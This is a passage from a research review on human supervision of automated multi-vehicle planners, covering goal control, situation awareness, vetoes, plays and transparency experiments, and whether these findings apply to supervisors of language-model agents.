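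A planner that assigns vehicles to targets has passed that point whether or not the supervisor controls its goals. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to expect a loss of awareness with all three MIT interfaces, but we can't use it to estimate how much of that loss goal control would recover.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, dispute that this pattern carries over to complex jobs. They studied professional nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Professionals can rely on procedures and long experience of their plant, which most laboratory participants lack. However, failing to find a trade-off is weak evidence that none exists unless the study could have detected one. The MIT participants were new to the system, so in this respect they are closer to the laboratory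 participants.

Leaving people even one decision may help them stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand while a computer helped with a third task, targeting. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also made that decision. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, although they had more to do.

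This result is hard to explain if every extra task draws on a fixed supply of attention. It gives some support to leaving supervisors a real decision, such as whether to approve a strike. But a fast response doesn't prove that the pilots understood the situation better.

### Four aircraft and four levels of help

Mitchell and colleagues tested how much help a person needs to supervise four simulated aircraft. Their 12 participants had to destroy 19 targets within set time windows, and three people used each version of the software.

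| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested delaying particular targets |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator used a veto |

In the super active version, operators had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. In every version, they planned routes aircraft by aircraft, and nobody set goals for a planner. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of help with vehicle-level control. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

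Operators using the active version scored worst in the busier session, significantly lower than those using the super active version (p = 0.032). They also requested the most target delays. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that seeing future busy periods had led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four aircraft when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. Control over goals could have the same effect, because operators can always try another setting.

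Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed attention accounted for 63% of aircraft waiting time in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. More waiting of this kind correlated strongly with lower performance scores (r = −0.89), partly because a missed target counted as 30 seconds of waiting and also lost the operator points.

Overall awareness did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.112). In follow-up tests, operators with the super active version had the best comprehension scores, which seems to contradict the out-of-the-loop research. But the comprehension score depended partly on how long aircraft waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. The super active version fires by itself, which removes most of that waiting, so it may have raised the scores without improving operators' comprehension.

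The researchers had also planned to measure awareness by the accuracy of answers to chat questions, as Clare later did, but they dropped this measure because it did not agree with the score based on observers' ratings. Given the problem with that score, the chat questions were not clearly the worse measure. Still, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the later MIT experiment, which used chat answers for one of its two awareness measures.

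Operators answered the same questions most slowly with the manual version. Those using the super active version were not significantly faster, even though they no longer had to arm or fire anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators needed more mental effort to follow events they were not directing. That would fit the pilots' slower responses under full automation. However, with only three people per version, individual differences could easily produce the same pattern.

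Operators or their software fired eight times on a target that the orders had removed, and seven of these errors came in the busier session. The report's summary links the errors to the super active version, but the difference between versions was not significant (p = 0.878), and the manual version also had more errors than the two in the middle. The data are too sparse to show that a veto is more dangerous than direct control.

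People may not use a veto as designers intend. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues that compared approving the computer's actions with vetoing them. Participants with a veto tended to carry out the suggested action themselves before the computer could. Performance did not differ between the two conditions, perhaps because they had become nearly the same in practice. In a follow-up, the researchers shortened the time allowed for a veto, and workload rose and performance fell.

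### Delegating with plays

A play, such as "Patrol the border", is a named routine that a supervisor can call to direct one or more vehicles, much as a coach calls a play in sport. It is more specific than a goal because it specifies how the vehicles should do the task, but the supervisor does not have to direct every movement.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested plays in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots*. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag against a team of the same size. Participants could direct the robots with plays, with waypoints marking a route, or with both.

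People performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they rated their workload slightly higher. Plays saved effort when a standard response was good enough, and waypoints let people handle situations that no play suited. In another of the experiments, flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight. Choosing how to direct each robot takes time, and a person with eight robots has less time for each.

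The MIT operators supervised four vehicles, so these results support giving them some direct control as well as control over goals. But the robots had no planner that scored complete schedules. When a planner assigns all the vehicles together, a command to one can disrupt the plans for the other three.

### Who should decide how much the vehicles decide?

The level of control can change during a mission. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared three ways of changing it. Participants supervised 200 simulated robots searching the wilderness for five missing people. The robots also found objects, and participants had to decide whether each came from a missing person's backpack.

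In one condition, the robots changed their own level of autonomy and the participant only classified objects. In another, only the participant could change the level of autonomy, and robots on assigned tasks stopped when they finished. In the shared condition, participants could send robots to an area, and the robots chose new areas themselves afterwards.

In their first experiment, with 12 participants, Hardin and Goodrich found no significant difference among the three conditions in performance on the main task, finding people. For the second, with 18 participants, they slowed the robots and made the sensors less reliable, which they acknowledged made human input more important.

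| Second experiment | Robots decide | Supervisor decides | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time robots sat idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to classify an object (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The robots covered the most ground when they decided for themselves, but found the fewest missing people. Participants directed the search to more promising places than the robots did. Shared control and supervisor-only control both worked well for finding people, but shared control took less management and had the highest calculated probability of success, at about 57%.

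Hardin and Goodrich conclude that shared control was best. It ranked first on more of their measures than the alternatives, but they chose the measures and decided how important each was. Its clearest advantage over supervisor-only control was that robots kept working while the supervisor was busy.

Under supervisor-only control, robots sat idle partly because participants did not notice that the robots had finished, were too busy to respond, or had trouble finding them on the screen. Hardin and Goodrich did not measure awareness separately, so their results cannot show how much each cause contributed.

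Goal control has the same practical advantage as the shared condition, since the planner keeps planning when the supervisor is busy. But robots pursuing an outdated goal are harder to notice than idle ones. A supervisor who forgets to change the planner's priorities may see four active vehicles and assume that nothing is wrong.

### What human guidance adds to a planner

Cummings and colleagues at MIT also compared a planner that people guided with the same planner left almost alone. The guided results came from their replanning study, in which people could edit the schedules and send vehicles to search particular places. For the unguided planner, they had one person approve every plan and add no search tasks in 27 sessions.

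| Outcome | Guided compared with unguided |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every replanning interval |
| Area covered | Up to 30% more with a prompt every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time targets were tracked | No detectable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = 0.97) |

The planner looked only four waypoints ahead because the time needed to calculate a search route grows exponentially with the route's length. It could therefore miss a promising area on the far side of the map, while a person could see the gap and create a search task there. People may also have been better at judging when to search an area again, since their advantage was larger in finding targets than in covering ground.

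Human guidance no longer increased the area searched at the longest replanning interval, because the unguided planner covered more area than it had at shorter intervals. Vehicles searched when they had no other tasks, and longer gaps between approved plans left more time for this. Some of the benefit of human guidance at shorter intervals may therefore have come from compensating for a replanning schedule that suited the software badly.

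Tracking depends on rapid calculation, and the planner already kept targets in view 79% to 99% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Destroying hostile targets followed a fixed procedure once the operator had identified them.

The 50% figure probably overstates what a typical supervisor would add. Cummings and colleagues compared the obedient operator only with the nine participants who followed the prompts to replan, a group that outperformed the other 22. Including all 31 participants would give a better estimate of the benefit in practice.

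In addition, people helped the planner by assigning tasks and editing plans, not by changing its objective function. The results show that human knowledge can improve a planner's search, but not that people should supply that knowledge by adjusting weights. In this case, a search task specified where the planner should look, which a higher weight on searching could not have done.

Cummings and colleagues also argue that directing a network of vehicles through high-level tasks substantially reduces workload compared with commanding them individually. They cite earlier research, and the claim is consistent with the arithmetic of interaction times. Their own experiment did not test it, because no operator commanded vehicles individually. The guided operators were busy for 44% of the session on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research had found that performance could drop. This suggests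 that one person could manage this mission using tasks and plans, but it does not show how much harder commanding individual vehicles would have been.

### The wish to assign vehicles directly

In Clare's experiment, 16 of 30 participants (53%) wanted to assign vehicles themselves. The true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Even if it were 36%, many operators would want a kind of control that the designers deliberately left out.

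The planner's assignments may have been poor. Operators could also have been reacting to assignments that the screen did not explain. Explaining the assignments might satisfy some operators without giving them another control to manage.

The earlier bidding example shows how a direct command can lower a plan's score. Tracking a ship would add 0.6 to the helicopter's plan score and 0.4 to the fixed-wing aircraft's. An operator who insists on the fixed-wing aircraft therefore gives up 0.2 points by the planner's scoring. That is worthwhile if the operator has information the planner lacks, such as that fog will soon ground the helicopter, but not if the operator merely dislikes seeing the aircraft turn away from the ship.

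Hardin and Goodrich noticed that supervisors often sent robots on long journeys when other robots were closer to the search area. Prior knowledge of where to look did not significantly improve most results, and the researchers thought that such poor assignments had partly cancelled its benefit.

The RoboFlag results support vehicle-level control more strongly, because people controlling four robots did better when they could switch between plays and direct commands. A reasonable design would let supervisors command a vehicle occasionally while the planner directs the others. It should also show how much the command worsens the rest of the plan, so the supervisor can withdraw it.

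### Supervisors who only monitor

At the lowest level of control, the supervisor watches and reports but changes nothing. Wang and colleagues studied this situation with simulated self-driving cars and drones. After about ten seconds of ordinary travel, up to three other vehicles converged on the one the participant was watching. Participants then reported the number of hazards, where they were and the order in which they appeared.

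Participants watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or did both. The screens were off when they used only the vest. The table shows their average ratings of their own awareness, where higher is better.

| Source of information | Cars | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Camera views only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vibrating vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 |

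The vest significantly improved ratings of awareness, with or without the cameras, and self-rated workload did not differ significantly between the three setups (p = 0.46). For drones, adding vibrations raised the average awareness rating by 5.5 points, about as much as the difference between cars and drones when supervisors had only cameras. Better information can therefore make supervisors feel more aware even when they have no more control. This makes it hard to separate the effects of control and information in studies such as NASA's, which gave participants sliders and a table of reasons together.

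Oddly, people felt more aware with the screens off than with the cameras on. The vest pointed to each hazard directly, so they may have known more about the hazards while knowing less about everything else, or they may only have felt more confident. Checking the accuracy of the participants' reports could have settled this, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings.

The lower ratings for drones also cannot be attributed to the type of vehicle alone, because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around a drone but from only eight positions on one level around a car.

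Nobody in the experiment could steer a vehicle, change a plan or set a goal, so the experiment cannot show how much awareness people lose by only monitoring. Each hazard also appeared within seconds, when participants were expecting it, whereas complacency has time to develop when supervisors watch for hours while almost nothing happens.

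## Why might goal control affect situation awareness?

Operators with the multi-objective interface scored best on both of MIT's measures of awareness. Averaged over the two missions, they answered 95% of the chat questions correctly, compared with 80% for the single-objective group and 75% for the fixed-objective group. They correctly relabelled 78% of the unknown targets they found, compared with 70% and 43% respectively. These differences are not significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, so any explanation of them is provisional.

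An explanation also has to account for the results on both measures. Both groups with goal control relabelled many more targets than the fixed-objective group, but only the multi-objective group stood out on the chat questions. Clare suggests several causes, grouped into five in the table. The experiment compared whole interfaces, so it could not isolate any of them.

| Explanation | Proposed chain of causes | What it predicts |
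|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Operators have to keep the planner's goals up to date, so they watch for changes that matter | People who manage goals more actively know more |
| Learning | Operators change a goal, see the new plan and learn how the planner responds | Operators can anticipate the vehicles and find the planner less opaque |
| Fewer steps | The planner already pursues the operator's aims, so its plans need fewer corrections | Judging plans takes fewer steps and less time |
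| Time on the map | Operators leave the comparison screen sooner and see more of the mission | The least busy operators have the best awareness |
| Reminders | Operators see the mission's goals more often and notice what bears on them | More frequent reminders improve awareness with any interface |

Goal control could improve awareness by giving operators more to do, through engagement and learning, or by giving them less to do, through fewer steps and more time on the map. Both explanations could be true if managing goals makes operators look at the mission and correcting plans does not. But if an interface adds many goal changes, the extra work could easily offset the benefits of engagement and learning.

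### Engagement with the goals

Clare thought the multi-objective interface supported perception, the first level of situation awareness, because operators had to notice changes in the mission or its orders to keep the objective function suitable. For example, an operator who has deselected hostile destruction needs to notice the message permitting strikes, or the planner will never schedule one. Clare and colleagues similarly attribute the better awareness to operators being "more actively involved with goal management".

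Activity alone does not seem to be enough to improve awareness. Single-objective operators changed the goals more than twice as often as multi-objective operators, yet they scored lower on the chat questions (p = 0.057) and no better on relabelling (p = 0.34).

The explanation can still hold if situation awareness depends on why operators change goals. Single-objective operators often had to switch goals just to get around the one-priority limit, which they could do without looking at the map. Multi-objective operators could leave the settings alone until something happened. Choosing a combination of goals also requires considering all five quantities, rather than only deciding which is most urgent.

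An analyst could test this by using the simulator's logs to measure the share of each operator's goal changes that came within, say, 30 seconds of a new order or a newly found target. If engagement improves awareness, operators with a larger share of such changes should have had better awareness, whichever interface they used. However, people who notice more will also react to more events, so a correlation would not prove that managing goals had made them attentive.

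Engagement should also help more when orders change, and the averages are consistent with this. The multi-objective group led the fixed-objective group in relabelling by 25 percentage points under constant orders and by 43 under changing ones. For chat answers, it led by 15 and 25 points. But in the changing mission, when the fixed-objective group refused a forbidden strike, the target's label reset to unknown. If Clare scored the labels as they stood at the end, a refusal could have erased a correct answer. Such refusals cannot explain the gap under constant orders, where strikes were allowed.

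Engagement may also have worked more narrowly than Clare suggests, by drawing operators' attention to the chat window. New orders, information about unknown targets and the awareness questions all arrived there. Operators who could act on new orders by resetting the planner had more reason to watch the window, so they may have read the other messages sooner too. That would explain more relabelling and faster replies even if operators understood what was happening on the map no better. It would not explain the accuracy of chat answers as well, because operators who read a question sooner would still need to know the answer.

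### Learning how the planner behaves

The idea that people learn about a planner by adjusting it predates the MIT experiment. Clare cites a doctoral thesis by Marquez, who built a path-planning aid for lunar exploration. Marquez concluded that users should be able to change the aid's cost function, the formula it used to compare routes, and see how the solution changed. Clare expected goal control to improve projection, the third level of situation awareness, because operators would better understand what the vehicles would do under a plan.

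The multi-objective interface is better suited to this kind of learning. Suppose an operator has selected tracking and fuel efficiency, then deselects fuel efficiency. Only one weight has changed, so if little else has happened in the meantime, a difference between the old and new proposals probably comes from that weight. With the single-objective interface, every switch lowers one weight and raises another. An operator who switches from tracking to destruction and sees an aircraft turn away cannot tell which of the two changes caused the turn. This could be why the single-objective group did not have the best awareness despite making many changes.

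But participants' comments suggest that they didn't learn much. People in all three groups found the planner's decisions puzzling or poor, including the multi-objective operator who wrote about having to trick the planner.

The final survey included a more direct test, a question about whether participants understood how changing the priorities affected the planner's plans. Neither publication reports the answers, although both report how many people thought the planner was fast enough.

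Learning also has little direct connection with the largest difference in the results, because even a person who understood the planner perfectly would need to read a message to know that a ship was hostile. Neither publication lists the chat questions, so it is unclear whether any were about what the vehicles would do next. Any such question would have been difficult, because the vehicles could swap tasks after the operator approved a plan.

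If operators learned to predict the planner by changing its goals, those with goal control should have improved more between their first and second missions than the fixed-objective group. Clare reports an effect of mission order only for confidence, which was higher when the constant mission came first (p = 0.026). That result covers all three groups, and people can gain confidence in a planner without learning to predict it.

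### Fewer steps in judging a plan

Before running the experiment, Clare used a model called the Human-Automation Collaboration Taxonomy to work out how goal control might help. It divides a joint decision into three roles and rates each from −2 (the automation does everything) to 2 (the person does everything), with 0 meaning they share the role equally.

| Role | What it involves | Clare's rating without goal control | Reason |
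|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Keeps the decision moving from one phase to the next | 2 | The operator decided when to replan, edit and accept |
| Generator | Develops workable plans and begins to evaluate them | −1 | The operator could add tasks but not change how the planner evaluated plans |
| Decider | Makes the final choice | 1 | The planner presented one plan, and only the operator could veto it |

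In the model, dragging a task into the schedule returns the process to the generator, which calculates new plans. The planner then selects one, and the operator judges it. With goal control, the operator instead changes how the planner selects the best plan, which is a shorter loop in the model.

Clare writes that this would move the decider role from −1 to 0, but that role's earlier rating was 1. A decider rating of 0 also doesn't match the model's definitions, because it would give the automation a veto, which goal control does not do. A change from −1 to 0 fits the generator role better, since that role was rated −1 because operators could not change the criteria for evaluating plans. On that reading, operators with goal control help define what makes a plan good before they see one, and they still make the final choice.

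Goal control saves the operator work mainly by removing the need to repeat corrections. Suppose new orders make tracking the top priority, but each of the planner's next ten proposals leaves three known targets unwatched. Correcting every proposal by hand would take 30 edits, and the operator would have to check the schedule after each one. With goal control, the operator might raise the weight on tracking once and then check only the ten finished plans.

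That is the best case, since single-objective operators changed the goals on two-thirds of their visits to the comparison screen, so one change was rarely enough for long. Clare did not count the steps operators took to judge a plan, and the time they spent on the comparison screen did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The experiment therefore does not directly support this part of the chain.

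Whether fewer steps would improve awareness is also uncertain. Dragging three targets into a schedule is tedious, but the operator has to know which targets they are. An operator who changes a single weight can approve the resulting schedule without looking at any of the targets. Researchers found the same risk when automation took over decisions and people became less aware of what was going on. Clare's argument depends on operators turning the attention they save to the rest of the mission.

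### More time to watch the map

Shorter visits to the comparison screen should have left operators more time to follow vehicles and targets on the map. Clare made this argument about the area covered, but it could apply equally to situation awareness.

The multi-objective group was the least busy in both missions, as this explanation requires, but the difference was small. Under changing orders, its operators had about 49 seconds more without recorded activity than the fixed-objective operators, who had about 11 minutes. Under constant orders, the difference was about 19 seconds. An extra 7% or less of free time seems too little to nearly double the share of targets that operators relabelled correctly under changing orders.

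The single-objective group is a bigger problem for this explanation because its operators were slightly busier than the fixed-objective group in both missions, yet relabelled far more targets correctly. Something other than free time must have produced most of that gap.

Free time could still help explain why the two groups with goal control differed. The multi-objective operators had 50 to 60 seconds more free time per mission than the single-objective operators and gave more accurate chat answers. Recording where people looked, as the NASA researchers did with airline dispatchers, would show whether operators spent this time watching the map.

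### Reminders of the mission's goals

Operators relabelled targets more accurately in the mission with changing orders than in the one with constant orders (p = 0.013). Average accuracy was higher in every group, by about 7 percentage points with the fixed-objective interface, 14 with the single-objective interface and 25 with the multi-objective interface. Clare suggests that receiving new orders every five minutes reminded operators of their goals, and that more specific goals guided how they conducted the mission.

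However, average chat accuracy was 83% in both missions. Reminders that improved awareness in general should have raised both measures.

A simpler explanation for the higher relabelling score may be that operators found targets earlier. Clare and colleagues report that operators found significantly more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission (p < 0.001). A message about a ship is easier to act on when the ship is already on the map. If it isn't, the operator has to remember the message or find it again later. The missions' different target locations could also have affected how easily operators matched each message to its target.

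All three groups received the same orders at the same times, so reminders in the orders cannot explain why results differed between the interfaces. But the comparison screen gave operators with goal control another reminder. Each time they opened it, about 30 times per mission, they saw a list of possible priorities and their current selection. Fixed-objective operators saw no list on that screen.

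Clare proposes an experiment on how often people receive reminders. The simplest version would use the mission with constant orders and the same map for everyone. Half the participants would receive the orders once, and half would receive the identical message every five minutes. Any difference in awareness would come from repetition, because both groups would have the same goals and targets.

### Seeing the goals or changing them

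The list of priorities is a larger problem for all the explanations based on control. Both adjustable interfaces displayed the planner's objectives in a panel and let operators change them, while the fixed-objective screen did neither. Operators with goal control may have been more aware simply because they could see the planner's objectives.

Clare and colleagues credit goal control with making the automation more transparent. They describe the comparison screen's transparency as operators' ability to try out tasks, change the objective function and edit the plan. This conflates transparency with control. A screen can display a planner's goals without letting operators change them, or let operators change a weight without showing what it does.

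The display explanation fits the relabelling results well, since both groups with a panel did much better than the group without one. The chat results are harder to explain this way, because the single-objective group had a panel but scored only slightly above the fixed-objective group. This may be because, under constant orders, multi-objective operators could select both tracking and destruction and see both orders whenever they looked at the panel, while single-objective operators could see only one. In that mission, the single-objective group scored 5 points below the fixed-objective group on chat questions. It scored 15 points above it in the changing mission, where a single priority often matched the orders. But with so few questions per person, chance could easily produce that pattern.

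The panel could give operators useful information even though they had chosen the settings themselves. Someone who selected area coverage four minutes ago and has since identified three targets may well have forgotten that choice. The panel would then correct a false belief about what the vehicles are doing, just as a dashboard light helps a driver who switched on the headlights hours earlier.

### Separating display from control

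The MIT research had no condition in which operators could see the panel but not change it. Under constant orders, experimenters could lock tracking and destruction at full weight, then hide those settings from one group and display them to another. Comparing these groups would show the effect of seeing the settings, and comparing the group that saw them with one using the ordinary multi-objective interface would show the effect of controlling them.

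A locked panel is less useful when orders change, because it would soon show the wrong priorities. A yoked design avoids this problem by giving some participants the choices that another participant made.

| Group | Who chooses the planner's goals | Can the operator see the goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The operator | Yes |
| Display only | A partner from the control group, whose choices the software replays | Yes |
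| Hidden goals | The same partner | No |

In each set of three operators, one would choose the planner's priorities and see them displayed, another would only see them, and the third would do neither. The planner would change its priorities at the same moments for all three. If the display-only operators knew as much as the operators who chose the priorities, control itself would have added little.

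The replayed choices would not always suit the person receiving them. For example, a partner might find an enemy tank and select hostile destruction at minute 12. A display-only operator who had not found that tank would then lose a tracking aircraft for no visible reason. Poor awareness could then result from a badly timed change rather than a lack of control. To reduce this problem, the experimenters could replay only the changes that followed new orders, since everyone receives those at the same time.

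Researchers could also show participants a recording of a partner's whole mission, pausing it at the same points where the partner was questioned and asking the same questions. The vehicles, targets and goals would then match exactly. But the viewer would have no work to do, so this comparison would measure the effect of losing all involvement, not just goal control. Using it alongside the yoked missions would give a better estimate than either alone.

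In both designs, the questions should cover the planner as well as the ships. Operators might learn from a panel that tracking has priority, but they might have to change the priority themselves to learn that an aircraft will probably turn back. A single awareness score would not show this difference.

### What information can do without control

Transparency experiments usually vary what people can see while leaving their control unchanged, so they are a rough guide to the effect of a display. A common framework, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model of 2014, divides the information into three levels: the automation's goals, the reasoning behind its advice, and the outcome it expects. The MIT panel added only the goals. The comparison screen showed all three groups a coarse forecast of search coverage and assigned tasks, but it showed none of them the planner's reasons,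 so people could still reasonably have called the planner opaque even if seeing the goals improved their awareness.

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh separated information from interaction more cleanly than the MIT experiment did. Their 90 online participants acted as commanders of a craft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt a landing. In each of ten scenarios, they looked at six charts of a proposed trajectory, made an initial decision, saw an AI adviser's recommendation, and made a final decision.

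The groups differed in two ways. Before the charts appeared, some participants saw nothing about conditions at Mars, some saw satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some saw the same information and had to answer questions about it. When the charts appeared, half the participants only looked at them, while the other half had to mark each one as good, bad or uncertain.

Participants who knew nothing about the conditions typically made the same initial decision as the AI in 60% to 85% of scenarios, compared with 80% to 95% for those who had the information (p = 0.0001 for the overall effect). The midpoints of these ranges suggest a gain of about 15 percentage points. Marking the charts did not significantly increase agreement (p = 0.089), and participants who had to mark them tended to report more mental demand and frustration.

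These results favor display over engagement as an explanation, though marking a chart is a weak form of engagement because it changes nothing. Nobody could alter the adviser's goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about control. Srivastava and colleagues did not report a separate comparison between seeing the conditions and answering questions about them.

They measured awareness by how often participants agreed with the AI before seeing its recommendation. Because the AI was always right, this measured correct decisions, which people can make without fully understanding the situation. The AI's perfect accuracy also weakens their claim that information reduced over-reliance. Final agreement averaged about 90% however much participants knew, because the less informed ones switched to the AI's answer more often, and switching was always the right choice. Participants also had no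 time limit, whereas an MIT operator who studied a display for an extra 20 seconds might miss something on the map.

The kind of information also matters. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. A panel that lists the planner's priorities is descriptive, while a flashing "Replan" button comes closer to telling the operator what to do. All the MIT groups had the button, but only the groups with goal control had the panel.

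Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* reviews studies of how transparency affects performance, response time, situation awareness and workload. Reviews of this research suggest that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or raising their reported workload, but more accurate use does not necessarily mean better situation awareness. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a US military technical report, examines how transparency and handoffs affect workload, situation awareness and trust.

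Together with the vibrating vest that made people feel more aware of hazards around vehicles they could not steer, these studies make it plausible that simply displaying the planner's weights accounts for a good part of the MIT result. How large a part cannot be estimated from these studies, because none of them showed people a planner's weights without letting them change those weights. A read-only list of the planner's current priorities beside the map would take little training to use and would not tempt people to keep adjusting them. If such a list produced most of the gain in awareness, designers would need to justify adjustable goals by their effect on the plans.

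## Do the findings apply to present-day AI agents?

The MIT findings may apply to AI agents built on language models, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent uses one to plan and carry out tasks, for example by searching the web, writing code or sending commands to drones.

People routinely change the goals they give these agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 programming sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. Yet no known study has compared people who can change an agent's goals with people who cannot and tested what each group knew about the agent's work. In some studies, people could change an agent's plan, but the researchers measured only trust, accuracy,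 workload or preference. Other studies measured something closer to awareness but did not vary control over goals.

### Words instead of weights

When an MIT operator changed a number, the planner scored every plan with the new number. The supervisor of a language-model agent instead writes a sentence, and the model produces a plan from that sentence and everything else in its input.

Giving an agent instructions in words avoids several limits of the MIT interfaces. Neither adjustable interface could express the ranked goals in the hardest order, but a supervisor could give an agent that order as written. The supervisor could also forbid an action outright, or add a goal that the designers never considered, such as keeping the aircraft away from a fishing fleet.

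However, nobody can inspect the agent's interpretation as a formula. If tracking has a weight of 1.0 and fuel 0.05, anyone can calculate how much fuel the planner would have to save before it gave up a target. That calculation isn't possible with "Put tracking first, but try to save fuel", which could mean never losing a target or losing one occasionally when fuel is short. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people's instructions often leave much of a task unspecified, and models fill the gaps in ways that can change with the model or the wording. The paper cites research on computer-generated charts in which models made consequential choices without the user noticing.

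This also makes it harder to learn about an agent by adjusting it. In eight sessions described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people edited the messages in a team of agents 24 times, sometimes to change the plan's goal, and reran the agents to see what changed. MIT operators could test a weight in much the same way, but a language model can respond differently to the same words, so a single rerun does not show that the edit caused the difference.

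### What happened when people edited an agent's plan

The largest of these studies, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), found little benefit from letting people edit plans. Its 248 online participants supervised an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, as it performed six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the actions, do both or do neither. The researchers set the tasks, so participants controlled the plan but not the goal.

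| Average result | Neither | Correct actions | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks carried out correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Correct judgements of whether to trust the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Editing helped with one flawed plan. In a currency task, the assistant had put two transactions into one step and therefore missed one. Nobody who had to accept the plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But in three tasks that started with a perfect plan, editing lowered the average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

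Editing did not make people better at recognising a flawed plan either. Every group averaged about 50% accuracy, which a person could match by trusting all six starting plans, because three of them were perfect. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of each group judged the plan correctly.

Involvement in both planning and execution raised workload, and He, Demartini and Gadiraju report that involvement lowered people's confidence in their decisions. At MIT, the operators with the most control over the goals were the most confident. The results may differ because rewriting a plan's steps can introduce mistakes, while ticking a checkbox can't. The success rates are out of date, because current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5. Misplaced trust may remain a problem, since a better model's mistakes can also look more plausible.

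*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to repair faulty plans for a team of agents. The 13 participants, all from one industry research lab, could describe a change in words and have a language model rewrite the plan, or edit a diagram of the plan themselves. Describing changes generally took less mental effort, but direct edits matched people's intentions more closely. Participants treated a rewrite of the whole plan like "rolling a dice".

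Participants could write anything, but this did not lead them to explain their aims and leave the steps to the model. Of their 178 written requests, 169 prescribed a correction instead of describing what was wrong. As the sessions went on, they checked intermediate results less and accepted answers that looked plausible. The study did not test what participants knew about the agents' work, but a supervisor who stops checking is likely to know less about it.

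Stating only the overall goal may not be the best level of control for these agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites observations of 19 developers using the coding tool Cursor, in which those who handed over a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into smaller ones. The developers chose how to delegate, so differences in skill could explain part of that result.

### What supervisors knew about the work

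The systems most like the MIT simulator let one person command several drones in plain language, but their evaluations provide little evidence about awareness. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that a language-model planner shortened missions by 64.2% and reduced self-rated workload compared with writing the code by hand. This comparison does not isolate the effect of control over goals. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one sentence into a mission for up to five drones. Its evaluation used 255 simulated missions and no human participants.

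In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about their awareness. Sixteen research and engineering staff at a company each supervised coding agents on two projects, for 20 minutes per project. They used ordinary tools on one project, and on the other they also had a planning screen, activity logs and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot | Significant? |
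|---|---|---|---|
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 | Yes |
| I felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 | No |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.9 | 4.1 | No |

Participants in both conditions could redirect the agents by typing to them, so the conditions differed mainly in information and planning support. Ratings of awareness rose by more than 2.5 points, while ratings of control barely changed. This fits the suspicion that the MIT operators benefited partly from seeing the planner's goals, not only from changing them.

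However, these are self-ratings, which may partly reflect how well the work went, since participants completed an average of 5.7 of the six tasks with ParallelPilot and 4.2 without it. The ratings may also reflect that participants knew which tool was new. Freeze probes would be a better test of situation awareness, but screen recordings would not. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using a coding agent, notes that scrolling and cursor movements do not prove attention, because people can leave a window open while looking elsewhere.

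Tests of knowledge give less favorable results than self-ratings. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants built a web program with either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that left the coding to them. Those who used the agent did better on this first task but understood their code less well when questioned about it. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, they did no better than the chatbot users. Participants still preferred the agent. The result resembles the out-of-the-loop problem in older automation, though the questions covered the finished code, not what the agent was doing as it worked.

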